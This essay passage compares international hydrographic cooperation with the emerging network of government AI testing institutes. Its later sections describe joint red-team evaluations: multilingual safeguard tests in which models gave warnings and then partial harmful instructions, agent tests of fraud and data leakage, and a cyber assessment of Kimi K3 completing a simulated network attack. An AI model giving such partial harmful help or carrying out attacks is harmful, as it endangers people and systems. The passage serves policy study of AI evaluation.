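Liability could make a tester more careful. Hydro International's *Who Looks After the Hydrographer?* argues that a hydrographer who may have to answer for his office's negligence has a reason to get its work right. It also quotes a lawyer, P.M. Troop, who called hydrography "an ultra-hazardous profession" and warned that offices must be ready to defend their standards in court.

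But the case law gives an office that fears being sued a reason to do less. Under Frankfurter's rule there is no liability for a light that the Coast Guard never builds, and under Harrington's there is none for a shoal that nobody finds. An AI tester could similarly reduce its risk by examining fewer models, or by publishing only alarming results, since a user is more likely to suffer from false reassurance than from a false alarm. For a federal centre this fear would be largely misplaced, given the exclusions in the Tort Claims Act. Any damages would also normally come from a general Treasury fund, not the agency's own budget.

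Reluctance to vouch for imperfect work is probably a greater danger than lawsuits. The hydrographer who dealt with the Arctic shoal, whom Harrington called "a perfectionist", didn't want to issue more than the first warning until he had better soundings. The service had also stopped issuing temporary and preliminary notices for fear of confusing people. Neither decision had much to do with liability. New Zealand, by contrast, used a preliminary notice for the rocks at Port Underwood.

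An AI tester also has to worry that a developer will put "tested by the government" in its advertisements. Keeping favourable results secret would prevent this, but users could not then tell a model that had passed from one that nobody had tested.

It is better to state exactly what the test showed. "Version 3.1 failed all 500 attempts at these tasks in October, using these tools" is more useful to a buyer than "The model is safe", and harder to turn into an endorsement. Specific warnings also helped Canada in court, because the chart and sailing directions showed that the Clipper Adventurer was leaving the well-surveyed area. A general disclaimer gives less protection. The US Coast Guard had labelled its light "unwatched", but the Supreme Court still let the case against it go ahead.

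Legislators could also write the maritime rule into the law that sets up a testing centre. The centre would not be liable for failing to find a danger, or for a result it had accurately described as uncertain. It would be liable if it knew that a published result was wrong and failed to correct it within a fixed time, say 14 days. The drawback is that some victims of careless testing would have no claim against the centre. They should still be able to sue the developer, who built the model and can change it. A court could treat a favourable public result as evidence that the developer had taken care, but it shouldn't be a complete defence, just as a captain with an official chart still has to keep a lookout.

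## Agreeing standards between countries

The corrected charts a captain must carry on a single voyage may come from several countries. In the late nineteenth century, a depth of 10 usually meant 10 fathoms (18.3 m) on a British chart but 10 metres on a French one. A captain who read the French figure as fathoms would think the water was almost twice as deep as it was.

### From a shared logbook to a treaty

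Governments agreed on weather records before they agreed on charts. In 1853, delegates from ten countries met in Brussels, largely at Maury's urging, and adopted a standard form for ships' logs. Maury could then combine wind records from Dutch and American captains in his tables. The delegates did not set up a permanent office.

Maritime congresses discussed charts in Washington in 1889 and in St Petersburg in 1908 and 1912, according to *100 years of international cooperation in hydrography* (Ehlers, 2021). The 1908 congress resolved that seamen and surveyors should hold a conference to agree on common chart symbols and abbreviations. Joseph Renaud, a French government hydrographer, saw that the resolution endorsed a goal but proposed no way to reach it. In 1912 he argued for a common method of making charts, but that year's congress had too many other subjects to deal with, and Britain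 did not attend. The IHO's official history (2019) credits Renaud with keeping the idea alive during the First World War by corresponding with his British counterpart.

Delegates from 24 countries met at a conference in London in June 1919. They spent three weeks discussing charts, sailing directions, lists of lights, Notices to Mariners and tide tables, and agreed unanimously to create a permanent bureau. A committee of three, including Renaud, drafted its statutes. Moitoret, in *The International Hydrographic Bureau*, calls Renaud the closest thing the Bureau had to a father. Renaud was a candidate to be one of its first directors but died on 13 May 1921, less than six weeks before it was established.

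The International Hydrographic Bureau started with 18 member states and an office in Monaco. Its members shared the cost according to the tonnage of their shipping. It collected every member's charts, compared their surveying methods and published what it learned. The conferences had produced resolutions, and the Bureau added staff to follow them up, though it could only advise.

In September 1921 the International Hydrographic Bureau had three directors, a secretary-general, two typists, a concierge and a boy attendant. By 1926 it had a staff of 16, according to Bermejo's *The History of the International Hydrographic Bureau*. In the 1970s, when the organisation had more than 40 members, it cut its staff from 19 to 15, not counting the directors. It managed with so few because specialists from the national offices did much of the technical work in committees, of which there were 24 by 1993.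 The drawback is that some jobs wait a long time. The Bureau accepted responsibility for the general map of the ocean floor in 1932, but the IHO did not inaugurate a permanent secretariat for it until October 2026.

The Bureau operated without a treaty for almost fifty years, and Ehlers compares its members to shareholders in a jointly owned office. The members began work on a convention in 1957 and approved the text in 1967, and it came into force on 22 September 1970. The convention made the Bureau an intergovernmental organisation, the IHO, with its own legal personality. It kept the Bureau's purposes and gave the IHO no power to compel its members.

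### Countries that stayed out or left

The organisers of the London conference did not invite Germany, Austria, Russia or Turkey, because diplomatic relations had not resumed after the war. Italy and the United States took part in the conference but did not join the Bureau at its founding. Italy had difficulty with the Bureau's planned link to the League of Nations, and the United States wanted a formal signed agreement. Both joined in early 1922, after the Bureau's president had visited Geneva and settled how far the League's "direction" of the Bureau would extend. By 1926, Germany had joined and Belgium had left.

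Membership fell from 22 in 1926 to 17 in 1937, as the economic crisis and worsening politics led countries to leave. The Bureau cut salaries and published less. Four more countries left during the Second World War, two of the three directors went home, and bombs damaged the building twice. The remaining director, Pierre de Vanssay de Blavous, kept the work going. Seven former members sent observers to the first postwar conference, in 1947, and many of the countries that had left soon rejoined.

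That conference also rejected a proposal to join the United Nations, because most delegates wanted a purely technical body outside general politics. This probably made it easier for countries to return. They also had a practical reason to do so, because their ships still needed foreign charts and a country outside the Bureau had no vote on how those charts would look.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

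The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) can publish a standard, but its members may ignore it. The standard gains force when a more powerful body refers to it. For charts, that body is usually the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets the rules for ships' equipment.

In 1982 an IHO conference set up a committee on exchanging digital chart data, which led to the S-57 format for electronic charts in 1992. In 1995 the IMO adopted performance standards for the electronic chart display, usually called ECDIS, that relied on the IHO's formats. Between 2012 and 2018 it made the displays compulsory for most large ships. Manufacturers then had to support S-57 to get their displays approved, and hydrographic offices had to publish in that format if they wanted ships to use their electronic charts.

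S-100, a framework for many kinds of marine data, is now replacing S-57. Suppose a ship needs 12 m of water, including a safety margin. If an S-57 chart has depth contours at 10 m and 15 m, the display has to use the 15 m line as the limit, so it marks water 13 m deep as unsafe. With S-100, an office can supply a dense grid of depths, from which the display can draw a 12 m line. The office can also supply tide forecasts. If the tide will be 1.5 m above chart datum, the ship can pass over a charted depth of 10.5 m.

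| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | IHO publishes the first edition of S-100 |
| May 2024 | IMO adopts revised rules for displays that use it |
| 1 January 2026 | Ships may start using S-100 displays |
| April 2026 | First group of S-100 product standards is in force |
| 1 January 2029 | Newly installed displays must meet the revised rules |

The dates for displays come from the IHO's *Major Milestone Achieved in Transition to Smart Navigation*, and Spatial Source's *Global S-100 framework implementation begins* (2026) reported the April step. The requirement for new displays to comply will take effect nineteen years after the first edition. That date could change, since UKHO (2025) warned shipowners that the plan "remains subject to possible revisions".

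The transition is slow partly because offices gain little from producing charts that no ship can display, and manufacturers gain little from making displays that have no charts to show. No approved S-100 display was available when the IHO declared the framework operational, according to the IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational*. The IHO's answer is to run the old and new systems side by side. Offices can produce charts in both formats, and Marine Link reports that the new displays must be able to read both. Ships therefore don't lose their charts on a set date, but an office that follows this plan has to maintain two versions of each chart for years.

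Citing a standard in law can also keep it from being updated. The IHO largely stopped changing S-57 in 2000 so that displays already at sea would keep working. AI tests stop being useful much sooner than chart formats do, so a law on AI testing should refer to a method or to the latest edition of a document, rather than to a fixed list of questions.

### Two charts of the same water

Under the IHO's system, each coastal state is responsible for charting its own waters, though it can ask another country to do the work.

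National offices sometimes publish electronic charts of the same water at the same scale. The S-57 rules forbid such overlaps because a ship's display has no basis for choosing between the charts and may show either. Some overlaps lie in disputed waters, where a government may fear that withdrawing its chart would look like giving up its claim. In 2018 the IHO adopted a resolution on removing overlaps that endanger ships, but it cannot withdraw a member's chart.

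Charts that meet exactly at a border can still be inconsistent. If one country draws its contours at 10 m and 15 m and its neighbour at 10 m and 20 m, a ship that needs 12 m of water will see the marked danger area grow as it crosses the border, although the seabed hasn't changed.

Two AI test results for the same model can conflict in a similar way, but it is usually better to keep both, because the difference may reveal an error or a change in the test set-up.

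### Countries that cannot survey their own waters

In 1972 at least 50 coastal states had no hydrographic service, and many others had a very limited one. The IHO's members decided that year that the Bureau should coordinate help for these states. The Bureau has since sent experts to advise governments, run training courses, encouraged richer offices to donate spare equipment and worked on donor-funded projects.

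Ehlers credits this work with encouraging more countries to set up services and join. Membership rose from 43 in 1972 to 69 in 2000, and the IHO's *Historic Outcomes at 2026 Assembly* (2026) puts it at 104. This growth is an achievement, but joining doesn't mean that a country surveys its own waters. Dozens of coastal states still leave their charting to UKHO. Training can produce competent hydrographers, but their work also requires continued funding for boats, fuel and salaries.

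S-100 could widen the gap, because an office that struggles to maintain one set of charts will find it harder to maintain two. According to the IHO (2026), John Nyberg asked members at a 2026 meeting of its standards committee to consider whether every country could take a meaningful part in the new standards. The IHO has approved a centre in Busan, South Korea, to help develop and introduce S-100 products. It will be the IHO's first office outside Monaco.

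### The network of AI institutes

The nearest AI equivalent of the IHO is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Government testing bodies founded it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as informal, and it has no treaty. In this respect it is more like the congresses Renaud attended than the Bureau he wanted.

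The Network has gone further than those congresses in one way, because its members have run tests together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of safeguards in different languages in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The paper found no later one.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages. Some prompts were harmless, and others were meant to draw out help with things such as crimes and privacy violations. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its judgments, with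 each institute covering one to three languages.

Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, with rates of acceptable answers within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Local speakers also found problems that an average would not show. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid refusing directly because it would sound impolite, so a tester who looked only for a direct refusal could misread the answer. Most results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages are weak evidence.

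The third exercise had two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and the UK led tests of hacking. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the first part used 158 tasks, half of them on fraud. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation. The agents worked with imitation tools, so nobody received a real fraudulent email, but an agent might have behaved differently with a real mailbox. The institutes wanted to learn how to run such tests and treated the scores as secondary.

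### Who runs the tests?

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada translated, checked answers and wrote analyses, but no document shows either of them running a model. Kenya's part grew when it wrote its own fraud tasks, but others ran and scored those tasks using their own tools. The automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

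Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in tests does not give a country control over them. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. Their evidence comes from published documents, and they can't tell from these whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their limited roles.

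Kenya's position is like that of coastal states that rely on another country's hydrographic office. This arrangement can produce good charts, and it may be the sensible choice for a small country. But if the larger office changes its priorities, the smaller country can't continue the work by itself. Just as training a hydrographer is of little use without a boat, training Kenyan testers would help only if somebody also paid for the computing power and secured continuing access to the models.

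### What the Network has published

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, including stating the purpose of a test in advance, reporting uncertainty and describing methods so that others can repeat the work. Its members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The hydrographers had uniform documents among their first aims, because sailors have to read foreign charts. Readers of AI evaluations also need to understand reports from other countries, so a fixed first page would be a good place to start, even if the rest of the report varied.

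A longer guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It covers automated tests of AI models, mostly existing tests of ability. It tells evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same criteria but lets them vary the instructions and settings to find the best a model can do. Suppose one institute gives a model standard instructions and scores it at 55%, while another spends a week improving the instructions and gets 70%. Both may have followed the guide, but only the second was trying to find the best the model could do. Anyone who compares the scores without knowing this will think the model has improved.

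The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. These tests are among the most important for safety and the least settled. Starting with the easier methods is reasonable, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. Until then, two institutes could follow the guide fully and still have no common way to test whether an agent will escape its sandbox.

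The guide is voluntary, but other rules could give it force, as the IMO's did for S-57. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes in a footnote. If the European Commission accepted the guide as one way to meet that requirement, developers would have a reason to use it. Government buyers could also accept it in their contracts.

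### Did the new name matter?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) had described technical bodies that aimed to advance AI safety and minimise harm. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, discussed measurement, public trust and the jobs that AI could create.

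The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since its own centre had dropped the word six months earlier, though no published document gives this as the reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a critical study from April 2026, argues that American withdrawal from joint testing had made the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". The United States did miss the third exercise, but it remains a member, and NIST publicised the February points of agreement on its website.

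The Network's work has shifted from joint tests to guidance. The change of name can't fully explain this, because the last published exercise took place five months earlier. Technical neutrality served the hydrographers well, and it may serve the Network too. But members may agree only on how to measure things that embarrass nobody. A hydrographic standard requires surveyors to look for rocks, and an AI testing standard that avoided dangerous behaviour would miss much of its purpose.

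### Kimi K3

The most substantial joint test of 2026 involved only two of the Network's members. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, so the assessment's warning came out before anyone could download them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

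| | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24%, and got six steps further on average in the network attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

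One success in ten attempts gives a very imprecise estimate of Kimi K3's true success rate, with a 95% range from below 1% to about 45%. The range for a model with seven successes starts at about 35%, so the two ranges overlap. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap because it includes the failed attempts. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result supports the testers' limited conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

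The testers called their work preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other institutes can now run the model on their own computers and check the result.

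This is a good example of two countries sharing a task, but the IHO normally expects a country to survey its own waters or ask another to do it. No Chinese institute took part in the assessment of Kimi K3, which may make Chinese readers less willing to trust the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### The Singapore Consensus and China

China was a founding member of the International Hydrographic Bureau in 1921, but it does not belong to the AI network. Chinese and Western researchers do work together in a less formal setting. Singapore held its second meeting on AI safety research in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome in July as the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, as well as of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,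 UK AISI and the EU AI Office.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies and countries competing over AI, and over open-weight models in particular, can still share much of their research on its risks, because everybody gains and nobody gives up much of an advantage. The argument is strongest for subjects such as filtering child abuse images out of training data. It is weaker for hacking tests, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power station contains information about how to do it, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give that to the other.

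The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities and states that it isn't a policy document. It doesn't assign the work to anyone, so Renaud's criticism of the 1908 resolution partly applies to it. One advantage is that the meeting has taken place twice and its organisers have updated the list.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report called for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it, share incident reports across borders, and help poorer countries obtain testing tools. The report says it doesn't speak for any country, so it is not official policy, but it shows that some Chinese companies and institutes have put their names to aims close to the Network's.

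The two sides might find it easiest to start with a shared incident form. It would need far less trust than a joint hacking test, and each side could benefit from learning how the other's agents had escaped. The hydrographers also began with a form, the ship's log of 1853, and took another 68 years to set up a bureau.

### What could replace national waters?

The IHO's system depends on knowing which country is responsible for which waters. A single AI model may be used in a hundred countries at once, so countries can't use borders to decide who should test it.

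One answer is to make the developer's home country responsible for testing, because its government can visit the company and pass laws that bind it. But the United States and China would then do most of the testing, and each would be examining companies it wants to succeed. The country where customers use a model can also have a claim. The EU can demand access to a model because the developer sells it there, wherever the company is based.

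Dividing the tests by language is closer to how hydrographic agencies divide charting by national waters, and the Network has already tried it. A Kenyan tester is likely to notice a dangerous answer in Kiswahili that a judge model misses, and the finding also helps Tanzania, where people speak Kiswahili too. The method has gaps, since the Network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. It also doesn't work for hacking tests, because a working attack program does the same damage whatever language its author spoke.

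Governments already partly divide the work by type of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that they often specialise in risks that fit their national priorities and expertise. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but several countries may test for hacking while none tests for fraud against the elderly. Nautical charts show unsurveyed areas as blanks. To make gaps in testing visible in the same way, the Network would need to publish a list of dangers that marks the ones no member is testing.

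Each country could also test the AI products used in its own hospitals, courts and power stations. Nobody else will do this, and the results depend on local rules and habits. The country would still rely on somebody else to test the underlying model.

Open-weight models are the hardest to assign because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, people can download and run them anywhere. They resemble the high seas, which no state owns. Countries have dealt with the high seas by agreement, for instance by assigning one coordinator to each radio-warning area. When a major open-weight model appears, the Network could similarly name one institute to lead the testing and another to repeat the most important part, with neither from the developer's home country. The work on Kimi K3 suggests that two institutes can publish a first result within a week.

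Few members have the staff to do this for hacking or biology, so the same two or three would usually lead. Naming a leader would still be useful, because other governments would know where to send a suspected error and whom to ask if no assessment appeared.
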